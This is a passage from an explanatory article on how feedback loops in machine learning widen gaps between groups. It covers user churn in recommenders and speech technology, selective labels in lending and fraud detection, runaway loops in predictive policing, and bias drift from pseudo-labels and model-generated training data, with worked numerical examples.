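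Both models also assume that arrivals don't depend on who already uses the service, but many people join because their friends have. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a recommender system, which picks items such as songs or posts for each user, with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second get a recommendation, and everyone else leaves. A newcomer replaces each person who leaves, and the chance that the newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. After one round, the expected numbers are 470 and 530. The first group keeps shrinking until few of its members are left, even though the recommender gets no worse for them, because they leave at a higher rate and their falling share brings in fewer newcomers like them.

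Recruitment like this would also remove what keeps the groups equal at m = 1.5. If the 2,000 arrivals split in proportion to current users, they reproduce the existing difference between the groups instead of diluting it. The growth factor becomes 1 + 2m² × exp(−m²), which is above one for every m. At m = 1.5, it is 1.47, compared with 0.58 when equal numbers arrive from each group. How a service finds new users may therefore matter as much as how sensitive current users are to errors.

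### Asking people whether they would stay

Hashimoto and colleagues used autocomplete to study how user retention depends on training data. They started with 366,361 tweets that an earlier project had estimated to be in either African American English or standard American English. They trained simple models to predict each word from the previous one, with African American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mixture, they trained one model to minimize average loss and another with a robust method designed to protect small groups, for ten models in all.

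Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments, each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, clicking on an on-screen keyboard while the system suggested words. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers counted a yes as staying. They collected 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in total.

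Running later rounds with real users would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated them. They fitted curves to the answers to show how satisfaction and willingness to continue vary with the training mixture, then put these curves into their equations. With average-loss training, about 70% of the simulated users writing African American English stayed, compared with 85% with the robust method.

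This is better evidence than an invented retention function, but it is still thin. The crowdworkers had no stake in the system, and an answer given after a ten-minute task may not predict whether someone keeps using the keyboard on their phone. The study also assigned people a dialect regardless of how they wrote, so some were copying out a dialect they didn't use. If 70% of 50 people say yes, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't indicate when someone would leave, and in the equations, losing 30% of users per round means something very different if a round lasts a week rather than a year.

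The workers' comments also suggested that they valued correct completions of slang words more than those of common words, although both counted equally in the training loss. This is a problem for the model, because a group's measured error may not reliably predict how many of its members will leave.

### Listeners who left

The largest set of real departures comes from a music service. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Amazon Music staff, studies popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favor what is already popular. It starts with a mathematical model in which a majority of listeners like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The recommender guesses each listener's group from their features. Each correct guess makes that group a little more likely to visit, and each wrong guess makes it less likely to. A group's visits therefore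 increase as long as the recommender is right about it more than half the time.

The recommender retrains quickly, while listeners change their habits slowly. Under these conditions, the minority starts to disengage when

p × v₁ × S₁₂ > (1 − p) × v₂ × S₂₂

Here p is the majority's share of all users, and v₁ and v₂ are the rates at which majority and minority users visit. S₁₂ measures how closely the typical majority listener resembles the typical minority listener, and S₂₂ measures how distinctive the typical minority listener is, both adjusted for the variation within each group. The left side is the majority's pull on the model toward mistaking minority listeners for majority ones. The right side is the minority's pull toward being recognized. Solving for p gives the threshold:

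p* = v₂S₂₂ / (v₁S₁₂ + v₂S₂₂)

If both groups visit equally often and S₁₂ is a quarter of S₂₂, the threshold is 80%. If the minority then visits half as often, perhaps after a bad update, the threshold drops to about 67%. So a service whose users are 75% mainstream would keep both groups in the first case and start to lose the minority in the second. The 67% figure is calculated with S₁₂ and S₂₂ held fixed, although both shift somewhat with the mix of visitors.

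The threshold can also be below one half, so a group can lose out without being outnumbered. In one simulation, the two groups were the same size and the threshold started at 53%. Both groups visited more and more often at first, so a company watching the early rounds would have seen nothing wrong. But the first group's visits rose faster, the threshold fell to 49%, and the second group then gradually stopped coming.

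If the groups are so different that S₁₂ is negative, both stay, whatever their shares, because the recommender can tell them apart and doesn't need to compromise between them. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, however, very different groups stayed equal in size because almost everybody left.

Shashidhar and colleagues then examined logs of about 410 million listener interactions with items on the music service. They classed listeners as niche if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, as mainstream if at least 70% were with popular ones, and as mixed otherwise. They counted anyone inactive for 30 days in a row as having left. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with a quarter of the mainstream ones. People who left had also tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, as one would expect if the top items didn't suit them.

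If these rates persisted, the long-run formula implies that the mainstream group's size relative to its arrivals would be twice the niche group's. The logs don't show whether niche listeners would eventually disappear, so the researchers fitted their model to the data and simulated 100,000 steps. Popularity bias emerged in the simulation. The study doesn't report whether the service's actual recommendations for niche listeners got worse after others like them had left.

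We also can't tell from the logs whether poor recommendations made people leave. The researchers describe the link between leaving and badly matched recommendations as a correlation. The service may not have had some of the music that niche listeners wanted, in which case no recommender could have kept them. Niche listeners may also be keener to try rival services, and someone who doesn't listen for 30 days may just be on holiday. The company could investigate with an experiment like Bing's, improving recommendations for a random half of its niche listeners and counting how many in each half were still using the service six months later.

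It's also unclear how closely taste in music is tied to social disadvantage. Poor recommendations aren't much of an injustice to a fan of obscure jazz, but taste and disadvantage do overlap. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) found that some countries have their own musical mainstream alongside the global one, so a listener with ordinary taste at home may look niche to a service that measures popularity worldwide. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites studies that found unequal service by language, gender and age as well as by taste. But the music study grouped people only by what they listened to, so its churn figures can't be applied to ethnic groups or speakers of a dialect.

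### People who stay

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of English varieties that speech technology tends to handle badly, in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Asked what they do when a device fails to understand them, 49.8% said they stop using it. The figure ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where only 25 people took part.

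This is hard to turn into a retention rate. Everyone in the survey reported using voice technology regularly, so the sample excluded people who had given up entirely. Many of those who "stop" must therefore come back, or stop using one device and keep another. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who presumably give up sometimes too. Liang and Wassink do cite Pospisil and colleagues' finding that about 76% of people who consider voice assistants too much trouble or worry will never return to them.

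Most respondents also tried to make the device understand them. When it failed, 83% repeated themselves, and of those outside Atlanta, who answered a more detailed list of questions, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. About a quarter of all respondents imitated the assistant's way of talking. "I put on my white voice when I use it," one person on the Gulf Coast said. These people still supply recordings, perhaps more than they would if the device understood them the first time. So a company that counted its users would find no loss of data from this group, even though the recordings contained less of the speech the model needs to learn.

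Other people stay because they have no alternative, like the customers of a bank that answers its phone with a speech recognizer. Their retention doesn't change with errors, so r′ is zero in the equation for *a*, and the part of the loop that depends on users leaving disappears. These users may still get equally bad service and be harmed more by it.

*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) found that a disadvantaged group of drivers did not leave the platform BlaBlaCar faster than other drivers, although they were free to leave. BlaBlaCar is a French platform where ordinary drivers sell seats on long trips they are already making. Passengers see each driver's name, photo and reviews before booking. Among drivers with at most five reviews, those with Arabic or African names or appearance earned 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers. Among drivers with more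 than 15 reviews, the gap was 3.3%.

The gap could appear to narrow because the worst-off minority drivers quit early, leaving the more successful ones. To check, the researchers went back to the drivers' profiles in December 2018 and counted a driver as gone if no new reviews had appeared. New drivers were more likely to quit, but the researchers found no evidence that minority newcomers quit more often than other newcomers. Across all levels of experience, minority drivers were somewhat more likely to continue.

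Minority newcomers seem to have adapted rather than left. Lambin and Palikot estimate that these newcomers set their prices 7.2% below the level that would have earned them the most in the short run, compared with 4.7% for other newcomers, and put more effort into their early trips. Good reviews then corrected passengers' low expectations. In this case, bad treatment led people to supply more information about themselves, which reduced the gap.

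This is a counterexample to the idea that people leave when a platform serves them badly, but it doesn't test the loop in machine learning. The bias came from passengers' beliefs rather than from a model trained on too little data. The stakes were also low, since the revenue gap for newcomers was about 62 cents per listing and most drivers would have made the trip anyway. And drivers can win over passengers by being punctual and friendly, while someone whose accent a speech recognizer gets wrong has no similar way to improve its next version, except by recording more speech in that accent. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of those who answered said they would give voice samples to help improve the technology, and 6.6% said they would not.

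## When decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded

A company loses data when its users leave, but an institution's own decisions can also determine which outcomes it records. When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so its next model can learn about repayment only from the people it approved. Outcomes that are observed only when a decision goes one way are called selective labels. Courts have the same problem because they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial if released, and employers never see the work of candidates they reject.

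With selective labels, an institution finds out about only one kind of mistake. If a bank lends to someone who can't repay, it loses money and records a default, and its next model will probably rate similar applicants as riskier. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing in its records shows the mistake, so retraining can't correct it.

### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally creditworthy groups apply for a $1,000 loan. In each group, 500 people are reliable, with a 95% chance of repaying, and 500 are risky, with a 65% chance. The bank earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $850 on a default, so it breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay. It approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 85%.

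The bank can't see which applicants are reliable, but a model gives each one a high or low score. The bank has lent to many people from group A but has few records from group B. The score sorts 90% of people in group A correctly, but only 60% of people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants with a high score | 450 | 300 |
| Risky applicants with a high score | 50 | 200 |
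| Repayment rate at a high score | 92% | 83% |
| Repayment rate at a low score | 68% | 77% |
| Loans approved | 500 | 0 |
| New repayment records | 500 | 0 |

The bank refuses everyone in group B, although the groups are identical and it applies the same threshold to both. Its calculation is correct, since lending to B's high scorers would lose money on average. But it turns away 500 reliable people in group B and only 50 in group A.

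A year later, the bank has 500 new records from A and none from B. If these raise the score's accuracy for A to 95%, the bank will approve 475 of A's reliable applicants instead of 450, and still none of B's. This is a Matthew effect, because A's existing advantage produced the records that increased it. The gap stops growing once the score for A is as accurate as the available information allows, but it doesn't close.

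A small difference in the score's initial accuracy can have a large effect. B's high scorers would reach the 85% threshold if the score were correct for two thirds of the group. At 69% accuracy, the bank would lend to 500 of them and start to learn from the results, but at 65% it would lend to none of them and have no results to learn from.

However, a less accurate score doesn't always reduce lending. If the bank broke even at a 75% repayment rate, it would approve everyone in group B, because even the low scorers repay 77% of the time. It would still refuse A's low scorers, so B would supply twice as many new records as A. An uninformative score leaves every estimate close to the group's average, which is 80% here. That makes it harder for the group to get loans if the bank's threshold is above the average, and easier if the threshold is below it.

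*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulated a new bank that lends on the basis of FICO scores, the credit scores widely used in the United States. The bank first lends to everyone above a cutoff, then fits a model to their repayments and uses it for later decisions. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the later decisions were essentially useless however much data the bank collected, because extra records of people with excellent credit are not much help in judging people with mediocre credit.

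They also proved that some learning methods can never recover from a cutoff that is too strict. These methods change a model only when it gets one of its training examples wrong. If a bank's cutoff is so strict that everyone it approves repays, the model makes no errors on the recorded loans, so the method never loosens the cutoff.

### What a credit file leaves out

Unlike the bank in the example, real banks can see how applicants have handled debts to other lenders. Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million Americans in *How Costly is Noise?*, and over 90% of the mortgage applicants in their sample had at least one other loan or credit card. Someone who can't get a mortgage can still build a record by paying off a car loan. A bank therefore loses less information by refusing an applicant than it does in the example, but people who have borrowed little from anyone remain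 hard to judge.

Blattner and Nelson used applicants' other debts to estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have repaid. They checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years, and how well a standard credit score had predicted this. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who kept up with payments had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

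The gap came mainly from the credit files, not from a model that compromised in favor of the majority. When Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, neither fitting a separate model to each group nor weighting the groups equally changed the gap much. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common among minority applicants.

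Together, thin files, past defaults and a narrow range of loans explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and about half of it for low-income ones, so thin files alone explain less. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults, whose first default may be harder to predict if their income is less steady. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce the gap.

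Blattner and Nelson then built a model of a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows about an applicant. They estimated that the standard deviation of the score's random error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. When they simulated equally precise scores for both groups, without changing anyone's actual risk of default, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by eight percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders no longer refusing people who deserved a loan.

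Approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, because better information also revealed some loans that lenders should not have made, which offset much of the gain. More accurate scores can therefore improve decisions about a group without getting its members many more loans.

These results support one part of the loop, in which poor files lead to mistaken refusals. Blattner and Nelson suggest that the refusals then keep the files poor, but they did not follow people long enough to measure this. Researchers could test it with the approach Bol and colleagues used for research grants, by checking whether people who narrowly got a first loan had more accurate credit scores several years later than people who narrowly missed one.

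### Corrections that use the same records

A lender that knows about these problems may try to make its model fairer by using a common standard called equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group. But the lender only knows who was creditworthy among the people it approved. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) showed that if the lender was stricter with one group in the past, its corrected model can still be unfair to that group.

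For example, suppose that 1,000 creditworthy people from each group once applied. The lender approved the 800 with the highest scores in group A, but only the top 400 in group B. It now picks a new cutoff for each group so that 80% of the creditworthy people in its records would pass:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people who applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Creditworthy people in the records | 800 | 400 |
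| Of these, people above the new cutoff | 640 | 320 |
| Share approved, according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| Share approved among all who applied | 64% | 32% |

The model looks perfectly fair in the recorded data, but a creditworthy person in group A is twice as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Because the lender was strict with group B in the past, the data include only B's strongest applicants, so the new cutoff for B is too high.

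Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in records from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the estimated figure was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% to 15% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people police stopped in each precinct were otherwise typical of their racial group there, which may not be true.

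A lender that keeps its rejected applications can make a similar adjustment. If it approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, it can count each approved applicant's outcome four times. If it approved none of them, the adjustment can't be made because there are no outcomes to count.

Some institutions fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that their refusals were correct. Banks often block account applications that a model flags as fraud, then label them as fraud when training the next model. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues simulated this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), using over 500,000 real applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They set each model to flag 5% of the applicants recorded as legitimate. But among older applicants who were actually legitimate, the share flagged rose from 8% to 30% over four rounds, and the gap between older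 and younger applicants widened. The gap still tended to grow when they set separate thresholds for the two age groups.

A bank ordinarily learns nothing from a mistaken refusal. In this case, the next model was trained on each false alarm as an example of fraud, so the errors multiplied.

### Approving people in order to learn

A lender can approve some uncertain applicants to find out what happens. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. In one version, the lender approves everyone it expects to be profitable and gives the others a chance that shrinks as their prospects get worse. It can then give extra weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be approved, as in the adjustment above. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, with enough data, such a policy lets the lender find the best decision rule.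 A non-random method, such as approving every twentieth applicant below the threshold, could also work.

In the example with two groups, the bank could experiment by lending to 100 of B's high scorers. On average 83 would repay and 17 would default, and the bank would lose $2,000. If it eventually learned to score B as accurately as A, it would make 500 loans to B each year and earn $35,000 on them. Lending to 100 of B's low scorers instead would lose $8,000, because 23 of them would default, so it is cheaper to experiment with applicants just below the threshold.

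Exploring may not improve the model much, though. A hundred outcomes may be too few, and if people's files contain little useful information, no number of outcomes will make their scores accurate. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the second problem matters more in US mortgage lending. Even then, a loan can help the borrower, because repaying it improves their file for future applications to any lender.

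Kilbertus and colleagues tested exploring policies on invented data and on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. They simulated 200 rounds of decisions about whom to release, aiming to release people who would not be arrested again. The exploring policies did slightly worse than a fixed threshold at first, but after round 100 their total results were better, including the early losses. They also released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates. But these were simulations, and the researchers point out that the records themselves probably suffered from selective labels.

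Banks sometimes explore without meaning to. US regulators periodically examine whether banks are meeting the credit needs of their local communities, and Blattner and Nelson found that banks lend more just before an examination. They used this increase to estimate how often borrowers who barely qualified would default within two years, and got 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. These rates are similar, so they give no sign that banks were holding minority applicants to a higher standard. Within each group they studied, these marginal borrowers defaulted one to six percentage points more often than the average borrower, so lending to people just below the usual standard had a limited cost.

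Exploring can harm borrowers as well as the lender. In the example, the lender loses $2,000 in total, and 17 people end up with a default on their record, which may make it harder for them to borrow again or rent a home. Much of the benefit goes to later applicants and to rival lenders, who can read the new credit files without having made the risky loans, so each lender has a reason to let another go first. In criminal justice, exploring means releasing some people a court would otherwise have detained, so a mistake may harm a stranger who had no say in the experiment.

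### When more records do harm

In all of these examples, a group suffers from having too few records, but in policing a group can suffer from having too many. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so a heavily patrolled neighborhood produces a lot of data. If a model then recommends still more patrols there, residents may face more searches and arrests because their neighborhood has so many records.

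In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this possibility in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by the company PredPol. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in the same small area for a while, and police get a daily list of the areas with the highest predictions.

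Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equally common among racial groups. However, police made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records of drug crime and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

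That run only reproduced an existing imbalance. To create a feedback loop, they added an assumption that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's predictions then became more concentrated in the areas it was already targeting. The simulation shows what the algorithm does if extra patrols find extra crime, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's objection that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys could be compared with police records. She argued that reports from the public can be biased too. They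 can, but a burglary victim's report doesn't depend on an officer having been there, so it shouldn't create the same loop.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a simple mathematical model. Imagine one officer, two neighborhoods, and an urn containing red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day:

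1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the neighborhood with that color.
3. If the officer finds a crime, one more ball of the same color goes into the urn.

The mix of balls represents the police's current beliefs about where crime happens. Suppose first that both neighborhoods have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share of red balls will eventually settle around 60%, perhaps a few points higher or lower. Nothing pulls it toward the correct share of 50%, and the initial bias tends to persist rather than grow.

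Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. The fair split would send 52.4% of patrols to B, because 11 ÷ (10 + 11) = 0.524. But if x is the current share of black balls, the expected share of black among newly added balls is

11x ÷ (11x + 10(1 − x))

When 50% of the balls in the urn are black, a new ball has a 52.4% chance of being black. When 52.4% are black, the chance is 54.8%. The odds of a new ball being black are always 1.1 times the odds already in the urn, so the share of black balls keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100%. The officer ends up patrolling only B, although B has barely more crime.

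This can take a long time. Starting from 100 balls of each color, B's share would, on average, take about 370 years of daily patrols to reach 60%. A force making 100 patrols a day would get there in less than four years. The process is also faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the system drops old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, where each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each round. Within 1,000 days, the simulation was sending nearly every patrol to the district with the higher rate.

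Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer goes. Putting numbers into Ensign and colleagues' formulas gives the long-run share of patrols in the busier area:

| Records used | Rates of 11% and 10% | Rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Only crimes that police discover | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, weighted equally | 53.6% | 59.9% |
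| Share in proportion to crime | 52.4% | 56.7% |

With equal weights, the error falls to between one and three percentage points. This is a large improvement, though Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reports don't remove the error completely. The improvement depends on their assumption that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. If people in one neighborhood distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports will be skewed too.

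Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that police discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. When a share x of patrols goes to B, the chances of adding a ball are then

- for A: (1 − x) × (A's crime rate) × x
- for B: x × (B's crime rate) × (1 − x)

The factors involving x are the same for both, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. This has much the same effect as giving extra weight to the outcomes of applicants whom a lender rarely approves. It requires no change to the prediction software, only to the records it receives. When Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

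The correction adjusts for how often police visit a neighborhood, but not for what they do there. If officers search people in A for behavior they would ignore in B, A's recorded crime rate will still be too high. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work if discovered crimes don't reflect the true crime rate.

### What field studies have measured

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) analyzed a randomized trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and were based on reported crimes rather than arrests. Brantingham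 and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on days when the algorithm chose. Arrests inside the patrol areas roughly doubled on those days, but these areas also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

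The algorithm did not make arrests noticeably more unequal than the analysts' choices did, although both could have been biased. The trial also couldn't show whether a loop develops over months, because it switched between the algorithm and the analyst from day to day, and one day's patrols could affect the later records that influenced both. To test for a loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for a long time and compare how their records and patrols changed. They would also need to count stops and searches, which this trial did not measure.

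The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analyzes more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol delivered to police. Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. This is evidence of unequal targeting in practice, but the reporters couldn't determine whether officers followed the predictions or made arrests because of them.

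Patrols can also reduce crime in the areas where they are sent. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compared areas in a large US jurisdiction and found that police presence prompted by an algorithm reduced serious property crime. If victims then report fewer crimes, the algorithm should send fewer patrols, which would weaken the feedback loop. Arrests for drug possession might not fall too, because police find many of these offenses only by looking for them.

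The policing loop can therefore produce a growing gap, but the people with the most records are the ones at a disadvantage. More data is an advantage only if it helps the people recorded. Even records of the same kind can help or harm, since repaying a loan makes it easier to borrow again and defaulting makes it harder. More arrest records may make a model more confident about a neighborhood without making it more accurate, and residents may be worse off even if it is accurate.

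## When a model labels or generates its own training data

A group's training data can get worse even if the group keeps using the system normally, because the model itself may write the labels. A speech recognition company gets free recordings from its customers, but correct transcripts are expensive because someone has to listen and type. To save money, the company can transcribe the recordings with its current recognizer and train the next one on the results. When the current recognizer gets a word wrong, the next version learns the mistake as the right answer. The bank that recorded its own refusals as fraud similarly treated its own decisions as correct labels.

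### How pseudo-labels help one group and mislead another

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and a developer then uses as training data. Developers turn to pseudo-labels when they have plenty of examples but human labels for only a few, which researchers call semi-supervised learning. A typical method works like this:

1. People label a small part of the data, and the developer trains a first model on it.
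2. The model predicts labels for the rest. It often looks at several altered copies of each example, such as a photo flipped or cropped, and averages its answers.
3. The method makes the average more decisive, so "60% dog" might become simply "dog."
4. The model trains on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, then assigns new pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats.

Training on the altered copies teaches the model to give the same answer when only unimportant details change. This is useful if the answer is right, but otherwise the model learns to make the same mistake about every copy.

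Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, analyzed a simple version in which the first model labels everything once. If every example has one clear correct label, then with 95% confidence a group's error after training is at most

share of the group's labels that are wrong + √(8.8/N)

where N is the number of examples from the group. Pseudo-labels increase N, which lowers the second term, but they also introduce wrong labels.

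Suppose two groups each have 100 human-labeled examples and 300 unlabeled ones. With the human labels alone, the limit on the error is 30% for both. Using all 400 examples cuts the second term to 15%. If the first model mislabels 10% of group A's unlabeled examples, 30 of A's 400 labels are wrong, and its limit falls to 22%. If it mislabels 25% of group B's, 75 of B's labels are wrong, and its limit rises to 34%. The break-even point is a starting error of about 20%. A developer couldn't use this as a practical cutoff, because these are limits on the error and not predictions of it. But they show how the limits for two groups with the same amount of data can move in opposite directions because the first model was better for one of them.

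To measure this, Zhu and colleagues divide a group's actual gain by the most it could have gained:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy with human labels alone) ÷ (accuracy if every label were correct − accuracy with human labels alone)

Here are some invented figures for the speech recognizer, giving the share of words it gets right:

| Group | Human labels alone | With pseudo-labels | All labels correct | Benefit ratio |
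|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accent | 85% | 94% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Minority accent, mild case | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Minority accent, severe case | 60% | 57% | 90% | −0.1 |

In the mild case, the majority gets a larger share of its possible benefit than the minority does, but the accuracy gap still shrinks from 25 points to 19 because the minority had more room to improve. In the severe case, the gap grows to 37 points. A lower benefit ratio for the worse-off group therefore does not by itself show a Matthew effect.

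Zhu and colleagues tested two popular methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first gave one method 250 human labels, 25 for each category. The model was already good at recognizing automobiles and got better, while its accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low. When they cut the total to 185 by giving five categories only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell below its starting level. With 150 unevenly divided labels, one method lowered accuracy on two categories and the other lowered it on four.

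In most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, though, categories with high initial accuracy improved without those with low initial accuracy getting worse. Some of the low-accuracy categories improved too, particularly when there were more human labels and they were more evenly divided. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a large network can improve on one category without getting worse on another, and because methods used in practice keep revising their pseudo-labels instead of assigning them once.

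They also trained models to recognize toxic online comments, grouping the comments by the race they mentioned and by whether they were toxic. With 400 labels drawn at random, three of the eight groups had negative benefit ratios. Balancing the labeled and unlabeled data left one negative ratio, and doubling the labels to 800 left none. But the groups that lost accuracy didn't follow a consistent racial pattern. After balancing at 400 labels, the only group that lost accuracy was harmless comments mentioning white people. Much of the difference between groups may be due to chance, because there were so few labels.

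### Mixing model labels with human ones

In semi-supervised learning, the developer knows which labels came from the model, but this is much harder to tell with data from the internet. People post photos with tags that a program suggested, or articles in small languages that a program translated, and developers later collect the tags and translations as if people had written them. Google researchers began to watermark their translation model's output because they worried that the model would learn from it.

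*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies training sets that mix human and model labels. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. The developer adds both to the training set and retrains the model on all the data so far. The kinds of photos people take stay the same in this setup, so only the labels can drift.

How far they drift depends on calibration. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the bias of their training data, whatever that bias is, to within some small error *d*. For example, if 70% of the cooks in the training data are women, a well-calibrated model will label about 70% of cooks as women. Let A be the bias that the model has added to the original human data. In the long run:

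1. A fraction k/(m+k) of the training data has labels from models, and these labels carry the added bias A. The human labels carry none.
2. The training data as a whole therefore has an added bias of A × k/(m+k).
3. The next model adds at most *d* to that.
4. The bias stops growing when A = A × k/(m+k) + d, so the most it can reach is

A = d × (m+k)/m

The final bias is at most twice *d* if people supply half of the new labels, and at most five times *d* if they supply a fifth. The rule for gaps applies here too, with *a* equal to k/(m+k). As long as people keep labeling, *a* is below one, so the bias levels off.

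Even a calibrated model can distort the next training set, depending on how it chooses its answers. Suppose that two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will label every one of them a nurse. A model that samples its answers will label about two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, which preserves the original proportions in the next training set. However, sampling makes more mistakes about individuals. It labels only about 56% of the photos correctly (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with about 67% when the model always gives the likeliest answer.

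A network that fits its training data exactly tends to reproduce uncertain labels in roughly the proportions it saw, as if it were sampling them, even if it always gives the most likely answer. This may explain why the share of images that the model labeled as dogs rose only slightly in Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, which used a set of images in which half were dogs. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. The share labeled as dogs rose by 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 when it supplied four fifths. Accuracy improved in both cases, so a developer would have had good reason to keep retraining.

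Gender labels were much less stable. Taori and Hashimoto looked at pictures of activities in which most of the people were women. About 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model labeled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied four fifths. Most of the distortion came from training the first model, which added 20 points before any feedback, while the feedback loop added five to seven more. In activities dominated by men, the labels became more male.

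The researchers also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences for 13 rounds, with the model writing four fifths of the new completions. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks in its text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely sequence of words, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This exceeded the formula's limit because the search method isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its data, kept the average down to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

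The loop doesn't always amplify something harmful. About 23% of the original human sentences were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. With the search method, the figure fell to 11.5%, so the loop exaggerated the model's tendency to be less toxic than its data.

### Generations of synthetic data

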